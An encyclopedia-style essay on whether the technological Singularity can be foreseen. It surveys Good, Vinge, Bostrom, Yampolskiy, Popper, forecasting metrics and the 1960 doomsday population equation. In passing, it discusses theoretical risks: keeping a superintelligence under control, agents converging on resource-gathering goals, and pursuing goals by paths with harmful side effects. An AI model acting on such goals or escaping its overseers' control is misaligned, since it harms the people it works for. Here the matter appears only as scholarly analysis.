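# Can the Singularity Be Understood in Advance? Arguments, Forecasts and Visions as Grounds for Belief about Transformative AI

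## What the Singularity is and what it would mean to foresee it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in history when greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress and radically changes human affairs. In most accounts, this intelligence is a machine. Researchers build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better at research than they are, it builds a better one, and development becomes too fast for people to follow. The idea began among mathematicians in the mid-twentieth century and has since spread through science fiction, economics, philosophy and the AI industry. People have believed in it on very different grounds, including equations fitted to economic data, surveys of researchers and, in at least one case, reported contact with an intelligence made of machines after taking ketamine.

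### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. The passage is a single sentence that doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. "Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function behaves wildly, so either mathematician could have chosen it.

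The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument does not establish how quickly each machine would lead to the next.

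Good was willing to forecast only as far as the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but of the later machines, which other machines would design, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "Singularity". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, described the event as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge saw four ways it could happen: computers become superhumanly intelligent, large networks do so together with their users, interfaces become so close that the person using them counts as superhuman, or people improve the brain biologically. He expected rapid change in each case and argued for this by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as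 natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would outpace humans in the same way.

Vinge thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also thought people could not foresee what would follow the Singularity, because they cannot think the thoughts of minds greater than their own. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

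He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, about four years of that window remain. AI developers and governments are choosing how much to build, how fast and under what rules. To choose sensibly, they need some belief about whether such an event is near, and being wrong in either direction could be harmful.

### Three claims under one name

Vinge's readers gave the word many meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine from the literature, among them general acceleration, a feedback loop of self-improving minds, a crisis of complexity, and the point when technical progress is fastest and begins to slow. Another was infinite progress in finite time, which he noted few people, if any, find plausible. Some critics nonetheless dismiss the whole idea because nothing in nature reaches infinity,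 but their objection applies only to the claim of infinite progress.

The most useful division dates from 1998, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims in a comment on Vinge's paper. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted the online discussion that included his comment. The first claim is that at some point technology develops extremely fast. Bostrom called this "Verticality", after the near-vertical line of such growth on a chart. The second is that people create a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically all intellectual work. The third is that beyond a certain point people can predict nothing useful about the world. This claim is known as the unpredictability claim, the prediction horizon or the event horizon thesis.

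Vinge seems to have believed all three, but they need not go together. For example, Vinge read von Neumann's conversation as describing rapid progress without superintelligence. Bostrom gave another example in molecular manufacturing, which builds objects atom by atom and could make progress very fast by present standards even if no mind were greater than a human one.

Superintelligence could also arrive without progress accelerating. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. If humans are at 100 in made-up units, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year, the machines draw level in year 30 and are 6 points ahead two years later. This might still feel like an explosion. Sandberg suggested that people notice small differences in intelligence near their own level but hardly notice them far below it,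 so steady growth could go almost unnoticed for decades and then seem sudden.

Unpredictability can also occur without speed or superintelligence. Just before the sentence about the singularity, Ulam reported von Neumann's worry that interest in science might fade and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Such a change would make most forecasts wrong even without intelligent machines. Bostrom took speed and superintelligence seriously but wrote, "I am not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes this passage in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

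Eden (2016) divides the idea differently. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, he finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. But he uses "discontinuity" to mean both a turning point in history and an event horizon past which nobody can see. A sharp break in events can be predictable, as when a demolition crew knows to the second when a building will collapse. Eden more convincingly distinguishes two scenarios that the word "singularity" covers, one in which machines surpass people and one in which people enhance themselves. Readers who confuse the two misunderstand each other.

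The claims can even conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay under the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, sorted believers into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The modest core claims of these schools support one another, but the bold versions conflict, so nobody can consistently believe them all. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts the bold event-horizon view that nobody can predict anything so late. It also contradicts the bold explosion view that faster minds would make progress faster than Moore's law predicts.

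Yudkowsky took the event horizon to be the original meaning of the word. Vinge's sentence about superhumanity suggests otherwise, and Sandberg observed that Vinge used several meanings in the same paper. Bostrom thought the dispute was partly about words. If superintelligence arrives and progress turns vertical but the results are predictable, one could say either that no Singularity happened or that one did and Vinge described it wrongly. The second option is better for asking whether people can foresee the Singularity, because a definition that includes unpredictability would settle the question before anyone looked at the evidence. Perhaps because of such confusion, the word has become less common. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use it much. Many writers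 now prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

### Four things to foresee

"Understanding the Singularity in advance" can mean at least four different achievements, and success at one guarantees nothing about the others.

The most basic kind of foresight is knowing whether the Singularity will happen at all. Vinge himself described how it might not. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, computer hardware would fall far short of the brain, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s, and the Singularity would never begin.

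Knowing that the Singularity will happen is separate from knowing when. People know they will die, but almost nobody knows the year. Someone could likewise be convinced by Good's argument and have no idea whether the intelligence explosion it describes is five years away or two hundred.

Another question is what the world would be like afterwards, including who or what would hold power, whether humans would survive, and what the new minds would do with matter and energy. Vinge offered "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind. Bostrom thought one could do better by working out what values the builders of a superintelligence would give it.

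What it would be like to live through the singularity is another question. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, has separate sections on the singularity seen from the outside and from the inside, and Bostrom's comment shows why the distinction is needed. If people today learned for certain that a future superintelligence will fill the universe with as much pleasure as physics allows, they would know a great deal about the world after the singularity but still have no idea how those pleasures feel.

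These questions differ in how easily their answers can be checked. Anyone can check a forecast of when the Singularity will happen once the predicted date has passed. Claims about what living in a transformed world would feel like are almost impossible to correct beforehand, however vivid they are.

### The grounds on which people believe

Bostrom (2009) remarked in *The Future of Humanity* that the future has traditionally been a theological topic. He thought people have often projected their hopes and fears onto it, and have rarely treated it as something to hold correct beliefs about. The grounds for belief in the Singularity range between these two attitudes.

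Theorists such as Good start from premises about minds and machines and reason to what must or could follow. Growth modelers fit equations to past population, output or computing power and extrapolate. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from many people. Individual futurists publish dated predictions over decades, building a track record. Scenario writers describe the coming years in concrete detail, and employees of AI companies report what they have seen inside them. Visionaries, among them the neuroscientist John Lilly and the psychedelic writer Terence McKenna, describe what drugs or mystical states appeared to show them. Religious prophets promise an end or transformation of the world on the authority of revelation.

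### How to keep score

A handful of ideas from the study of forecasting make it possible to hold all of these to one standard.

A forecast can be scored only if it is resolvable, meaning precise enough that observers will agree by a stated date whether it came true. "AI will change everything" is too vague to qualify. Vinge gave calendar dates for his forecast because Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising AI within thirty years for thirty years. The forecast is still only partly resolvable, because Vinge did not say which test would show that greater-than-human intelligence had arrived.

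Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and the Singularity is one event, so a forecaster can only be judged on other questions, in the hope that the skill carries over. Von Neumann's record suggests that it may not. His friend Ulam testified that most of von Neumann's guesses about politics before the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct", but that after 1945 he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too purely rational a view of history. Ulam did not list the guesses or record any probabilities, so readers cannot use his testimony to measure von Neumann's calibration.

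Where probabilities do exist, the usual score is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is

(p − o)²

and the score for a set of forecasts is the average. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. Now take ten forecasts at 70%, of which seven come true. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, only a little better than the shrug, although the calibration is perfect. Bold forecasts earn more and risk more: 95% scores 0.0025 when right and about 0.90 when wrong.

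Before looking at the details of a new case, a forecaster needs a starting probability, which usually comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the new one. If 3 of 20 comparable technologies arrived by the date their promoters gave, 15% is a sensible starting probability. But it is unclear which past cases are comparable to superintelligence. It might belong with steam power and electricity, which arrived and remade society, or with predicted ends of the world, none of which has happened. Vinge compares it to the rise of humankind, which gives a reference class with only one member.

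New evidence then changes the starting probability. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the Singularity approached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such automation is 90% probable if the Singularity is coming within twenty years and 60% probable if it is not. The ratio is then 1.5, so someone who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. The shift is modest because such automation would also spread in many scenarios where the Singularity never happens. The same arithmetic applies to a vision. If people in a given drug state would report all-powerful machines equally often whether or not such machines were coming, the ratio is 1, and the report does not change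 the probability, however overwhelming the experience.

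## Theoretical arguments about whether the world after superintelligence can be known

Scores and likelihood ratios help only if something people can observe today bears on the future they want to predict. The unpredictability claim is that nothing observable today bears on the world after superintelligence. This is much stronger than the claim that forecasts of that world will be poor, since it implies that no amount of care could produce a useful one. Vinge supported it with an analogy to animals, and Yampolskiy derived a version of it from the definition of superintelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing about history, made an argument about the growth of knowledge that leads to a similar conclusion.

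### The analogy with animals

Vinge argues that people cannot understand or foresee the affairs of superhuman minds, because those minds will be to people what people are to animals, and animals cannot understand or foresee human affairs.

The analogy with animals requires what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order from ours, rather than "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at very high speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thought. A weakly superhuman mind would resemble a good scientist with unlimited time, whom other people could follow if they were patient. Strong superhumanity might not come first. In *Singularity*, a message to an email list, Vinge (1998) granted that human minds copied onto computers would, in the most conservative case, be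 only weakly superhuman.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any mind could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. In Vinge's summary of the objection, a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, goldfish fail to understand people because they lack abstract thought, and there is no reason to expect a second gap of that kind above the human level. The physicist David Deutsch went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He held that other minds could exceed them only in speed and memory, which people can extend with computers. Nobody has been able to test this claim, and even if it is true, an explanation that takes ten thousand years to work through would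 not help someone who has to act within a year.

Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned what the analogy assumes about animals in a message to the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects probably understand nothing at all, he argued, so it is trivial that they do not understand people. He thought it fairer to ask whether an insect's built-in model of the world still works when people are part of that world, and it often does. Butterflies flee from large animals, which is sensible around people because some do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. None of these insects could foresee an election, but each copes with the parts of human behavior that matter to it. Finney concluded that people might be able to say simple, true things about superhuman minds even if they could not imagine what went on inside them.

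His examples refute the blanket claim that simpler creatures cannot predict more complex ones, but they are less reassuring than they seem, because natural selection fitted those instincts to large animals over millions of years, as insects with the wrong instincts died. Dodos, which had no such history with people, did not flee from the sailors who landed on Mauritius, and were extinct within about a century. People would likewise have no earlier encounters with superintelligence to learn from, although they can think about it beforehand.

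In a 1996 essay attached to his replies to critics, Vinge set aside the analogy with animals when he considered how superhuman minds might treat one another and people. He observed that people who reason from the human treatment of animals have much to fear, but he thought bacteria and business corporations were better guides. Bacteria exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Corporations merge, split and change size, and their knowledge can outlast them. Superhuman minds on fast networks might likewise merge to solve a hard problem and then split into smaller minds, "perhaps of merely human size". Vinge thus gave a fairly detailed picture of a world he called unknowable, and that picture depends heavily on the choice of analogy. The goldfish analogy suggests a world that people could not make sense of, while the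 bacteria analogy suggests one of constant sharing, and Vinge had no test for choosing between them.

The analogy applies to two of the four things to foresee, what the world would be like after superintelligence and what it would be like to live in it. It gives no reason to doubt forecasts of whether or when superintelligence will arrive. It is most convincing about lived experience. Vinge compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, where calling the child an enhanced embryo would miss most of what had happened. If minds can merge and divide, people who have only ever been one person have very little experience to help them imagine that life. Finney's reply does not rebut this point, since cockroaches get by without knowing what it is like to be human.

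### A proof from the definition of superintelligence

The proof in *Unpredictability of AI* does without analogies. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person. So the supposition is false, and nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

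A shorter version of the argument, from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, is that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence's actions would also be a superintelligence.

The argument depends on the word "always". If nobody can always predict a superintelligence's decisions, everybody who tries will get at least one wrong, but they could still get most of them right. A beginner at chess can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and anyone can foresee that a genius will leave a burning house. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its ultimate goals, but he allows that people may still do better than chance. He does not prove how much better, and he gives no measurements to support his rule of thumb that the predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in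 intelligence.

A person can also predict a decision without having the skill to make it. Someone with a second copy of a chess program, with the same settings and no randomness, can learn the program's next move while knowing nothing about chess. A defender of the proof can fairly reply that the copy, not its owner, is making the prediction. This method also can't be used until a superintelligence exists, because before then there is no copy to run.

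A more serious problem for the proof is that predictions can be probabilistic. Suppose a chess fan gives a grandmaster's actual moves a 50% chance on average and is well calibrated across many games. A machine that chose its moves at random using the fan's probabilities would play the grandmaster's move only about half the time, would soon blunder, and would lose to the grandmaster. The fan's beliefs are accurate and useful, but they do not amount to a grandmaster's skill. Similarly, a person could hold well-calibrated beliefs about a superintelligence without being superintelligent.

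Yampolskiy also points to known limits in computer science. According to Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behavior. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn exactly what some processes do is to run them. These limits apply to fully general methods or exact answers, so they leave room for proofs about particular programs and for rougher forecasts. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if one asks only about their large-scale behavior.

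The proof therefore limits only how well anyone can foresee the exact steps a superintelligence would take, which is one part of the question of what the world would be like afterwards. It has no bearing on whether or when such a system will exist.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky separates predicting an agent's actions from predicting their outcome. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes his description of "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yampolskiy's own examples in the paper illustrate this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing itself. Their developers did not know which moves the systems would choose, but they knew the systems would try to win and expected them to play well.

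Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player who is rated D points above an opponent is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a gap of 400 points, E = 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 91 points. If there are no draws, someone who gives the stronger player a 91% chance in every game will have an average Brier score of about 0.08, far better than the 0.25 of a person who always says 50%.

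The stronger player's moves are much harder to predict than the result. If the weaker player has an even chance of guessing each move, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all the moves in a forty-move game is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. With a larger rating gap of 800 points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.99, but the weaker player will probably guess fewer moves. So a forecaster can become surer of the result while becoming less sure of how it will come about.

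LessWrong applies this to superintelligence. If people can predict its goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if they do not know how. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can say anything about a smarter mind, but chess has several features that the future lacks.

One condition for predicting what a system will bring about is knowing its goal. Developers build chess programs to win, and the rules define winning. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in vague terms such as "make the world better". A forecaster who expects such a system to achieve its goal can still infer little about the outcome.

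Because chess has fixed rules, the weaker player can list every legal move, even without foreseeing the winning one. Nobody has a full list of possible moves in the real world. Yampolskiy quotes a discussion from Arbital, an online reference site, about agents that win by using facts their opponents do not know. The opponents could not recognize the winning strategy even if someone showed it to them beforehand. The discussion argues that people of the tenth century could not have anticipated the abilities of people in the twentieth, although both were human. People who only partly know the rules of a game cannot be as confident about the result as they could be in chess, because they do not know which moves are possible.

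Ratings are calculated from past games, and superintelligence has no record of playing against humanity. The 400-point gap also doesn't help predict which of several competing superintelligences would win, because two equally strong players each have an expected score of 0.5.

A forecast that White will win a chess game also gives people very little information, since it doesn't specify which pieces will be left on the board. That doesn't matter to chess players, but it would matter a great deal to people facing a superintelligence, because in this comparison they are among the pieces. Yampolskiy notes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he expects most of them to be unsafe or to have harmful side effects. For instance, people could know that a superintelligence will cure a disease without knowing what else it will do along the way.

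### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper argued that we cannot predict tomorrow's discoveries in full, because anyone who could state one in full would already have made it. He also claimed a more formal result, that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would finish the calculation only after the event. He thought this held for whole societies of predictors too. If he was right, people today cannot know what a superintelligence will discover, and the superintelligence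 cannot know its own later discoveries either.

Popper did not think his argument ruled out all social prediction. Economists can still predict what will tend to happen under given conditions. The argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge shapes them, but after superintelligence, new knowledge could shape most of them.

Even so, the argument doesn't support the idea of a special barrier at the Singularity, because it applies to every period. Nobody in 1757 could have described a transistor. Superintelligence would bring this ordinary limit on prediction closer. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, forecasting ten years ahead might become about as hard as forecasting a hundred years ahead is now. That would be a serious loss of foresight, but a matter of degree, unlike Vinge's opaque wall.

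People can also foresee that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. Good did this when he forecast ultraintelligent machines but declined to guess their later design principles. Chip makers planned around Moore's law for decades, although its later doublings depended on manufacturing methods that nobody had when the trend began. Popper's argument shows that such forecasts depend on someone finding the missing ideas in time, but not that they must fail.

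Deutsch adopted Popper's argument and distinguished prediction from prophecy. For him, a prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy is a claim to know what is not yet knowable. In his example of Russian roulette, the player does not know what will happen but knows how the gun works and how many chambers hold a bullet, and so can meaningfully assign a probability such as one in six. The future of civilization depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, so Deutsch thinks people do not know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He therefore rejected the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilization had a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century.

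Deutsch's distinction between prediction and prophecy helps sort claims about superintelligence. We can predict that it will not send signals faster than light, because this follows from well-tested physics. Naming the year it will arrive is prophecy unless someone can explain what is still missing and how long it will take to supply. But Deutsch's rule seems too strict about probabilities. People can collect many forecasts on questions where new ideas matter and check their calibration. If the forecasts are well calibrated, they carry information even though the forecasters had no good explanation to derive them from.

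Popper's argument bears on more of the four questions than the others do. It limits what can be known about the world after superintelligence, and also about whether and when superintelligence will arrive, because building it may require ideas that nobody has had. Vinge took this possibility seriously. When he ranked scenarios in September 1998, he put second the one in which there is no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. He invented a law for that world, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a thousandfold improvement would add only three times that amount.

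Vinge did not know whether the missing ideas would come, but he suggested what to watch for. If programmers kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on failure. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity was more likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line. These developments match his idea only loosely, and he presented it as unusually wild speculation, but he got the direction of the research roughly right without knowing what the researchers would find.

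### Values, physics and the point of preparing

Bostrom complained in 1998 that people did not notice how strong the unpredictability claim is. It means that nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity. If that were true, there would be no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would lead to which results.

The claim can be discouraging and still be true, but it creates a problem for anyone who makes it and also gives advice, as Vinge did. In 1993 he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions so that events would be less harmful, though the right nudge might not be clear. In 1998 he said that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". Neither remark makes sense if all speculation about such minds is equally worthless.

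Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends a more moderate position. It argues that people may be unable to say what new ideas and intentions superintelligent beings will have, but can still expect the changes to be profound. They should act early, because it will probably be too late once such beings exist. This position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable, since "the changes will be profound" and "it will be too late" are both predictions. Preparation needs very little foresight. If one policy leaves a 12% chance of disaster and another leaves 10%, the second is better, even if nobody can describe the world either would produce.

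Bostrom also thought that some definite predictions were possible. In the comment that *Unpredictability of AI* quotes, he predicted that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought forecasters should be able to predict some of their behavior using economic reasoning. And since the builders could influence a superintelligence's values, forecasters could list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it arrived. For each value, there is a state of the world that maximizes what that value favors. Bostrom called these states attractors and suggested that the world would probably settle into one of them, which would reduce an unlimited number of possible futures to a fairly short list.

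The list is a poor guide to the future unless a superintelligence has the values its builders intend. Bostrom knew that it might not, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Much AI safety research since then treats giving it the intended values as a central difficulty. His prediction about expansion into space needs only the weaker assumption that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Astronomers have seen no sign of such expansion elsewhere, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because they would also see none if no superintelligence had arisen within view.

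A related idea is that people can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its ultimate goal. The Arbital contributors imagine finding a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, an engineer could infer that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Yampolskiy goes further and claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. His paper states this in one sentence and cites earlier work without explaining the reasoning, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligent agent that could confirm it. Even if he is right, people could predict that such an agent will gather resources but not what it will do with them.

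Physics rules out some futures, whatever values prevail in them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented on Vinge's paper, argued that people can at least exclude these possibilities, and Vinge agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear but unattainable goals. Arbital's example is that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such limits are probably the most reliable knowledge anyone has about the world after superintelligence, but they leave out most of what people want to know, such as whether there will be humans aboard the spacecraft that cannot travel faster than light.

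### How the 1998 exchange ended

Hanson began the discussion that Brin and colleagues contributed to by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping they would examine it more critically than its fans usually did. Thirteen accepted, but I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did not. Vinge answered the comments, and from September 6 to 20 anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, where enthusiasts discussed radical technological change.

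Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could match the human mind, but these commenters mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In reply, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would lead to forms of progress that were "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that humans could understand higher minds in a general way. He had even come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast amount of unconscious processing behind it. On this view, the whole mind would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. But his intuition still favored the stronger claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

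In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in the milder wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion more years of technical progress might produce superhuman AI and a world that is hard to picture now. He found Vinge's suggestion radical because it had superhuman AI appearing within decades and transforming the world within a few years after that. He asked for an analysis that supported this timing, and complained that Vinge had only repeated his analogy between faster simulation and faster progress.

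In his next message, on September 16, Vinge restated the two points and added that they did not restrict what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson gave up, replying "O.K. Uncle" in the exchange, which also included Finney and colleagues. Hanson wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come were not part of the concept. He thought Vinge was unwilling to defend those opinions.

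Hanson was right that the milder claim has too little content. Nobody in the discussion explained how to measure how understandable an advance is, or how much less understandable the new ones would have to be, so the claim cannot be settled. The strong claim is more substantive, but none of the arguments for it shows that useful prediction is impossible.

Vinge still partly held the strong version. On September 19 he wrote that the change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or a goldfish. In the same message he agreed that people who became more than human would experience something closer to a horizon, which moves back as they approach it. Michael Lorrey, another list member, had suggested that for such people the Singularity would always be in the future. This may well be true, but it is of little use to people who have not been enhanced and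 have to decide now what to build.

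## Growth models and extrapolated trends

When Hanson asked Vinge for an analysis that supported his timing, Vinge repeated an analogy. Growth models are a more direct way to get a date. A modeler fits an equation to the past values of a quantity, such as population or economic output, and runs it forward. In some of these equations, the quantity becomes infinite on a particular date. The best-known of these dates was Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

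### How an equation produces a date

Much of the growth that people call explosive is only exponential, which means that the quantity grows by the same percentage every year. If N is the quantity and a is its growth rate, then

dN/dt = aN

If N grows 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years. It becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to N, so that growth depends on the square of N:

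dN/dt = aN²

The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N. Its rate of change is −(dN/dt)/N², which equals −a, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. If N starts at N₀, the solution is

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − aN₀t)

and the date is t = 1/(aN₀). For example, let N start at 1 and grow at first by 1% a year. It doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, and again after another 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Exponential growth from the same start would multiply N by only 2.7 in that time.

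Any exponent on N above 1 gives the same kind of result, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real population or economy can be infinite, so the date shows only that the equation must fail by then, not what will happen instead.

A forecast of the technological Singularity doesn't need this mathematics. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) pointed out that many believers argue only for exponential growth, as Ray Kurzweil does in predicting a Singularity around 2045. Walsh added that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Modelers have mostly worked with people and dollars, partly because these come in natural units.

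### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, applied such an equation to world population with two colleagues. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The result was

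N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the squared law above. The formula missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average. In the calendar, 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, but the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was probably a joke.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

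| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's main fault was underestimating the population. In the 1970s and 1980s it did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern estimates that it fell below the prediction in about 1993, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The predicted and actual populations were so close in those years that small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

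The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The economist David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. To someone who checked only the totals, the forecast would have looked accurate for a quarter of a century after the process behind it had stopped. Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends should therefore watch the growth rate as well as the level.

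The process stopped because falling death rates, rather than bigger families, had driven the growth. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, and parents then chose to have fewer, especially once they lived in cities and had contraception. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) gives this explanation and adds that the United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

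The paper's subtitle limits the forecast to the case in which population keeps growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. The paper also proposes a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding population steady, and calculates that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. Nobody built such a device, but the birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level.

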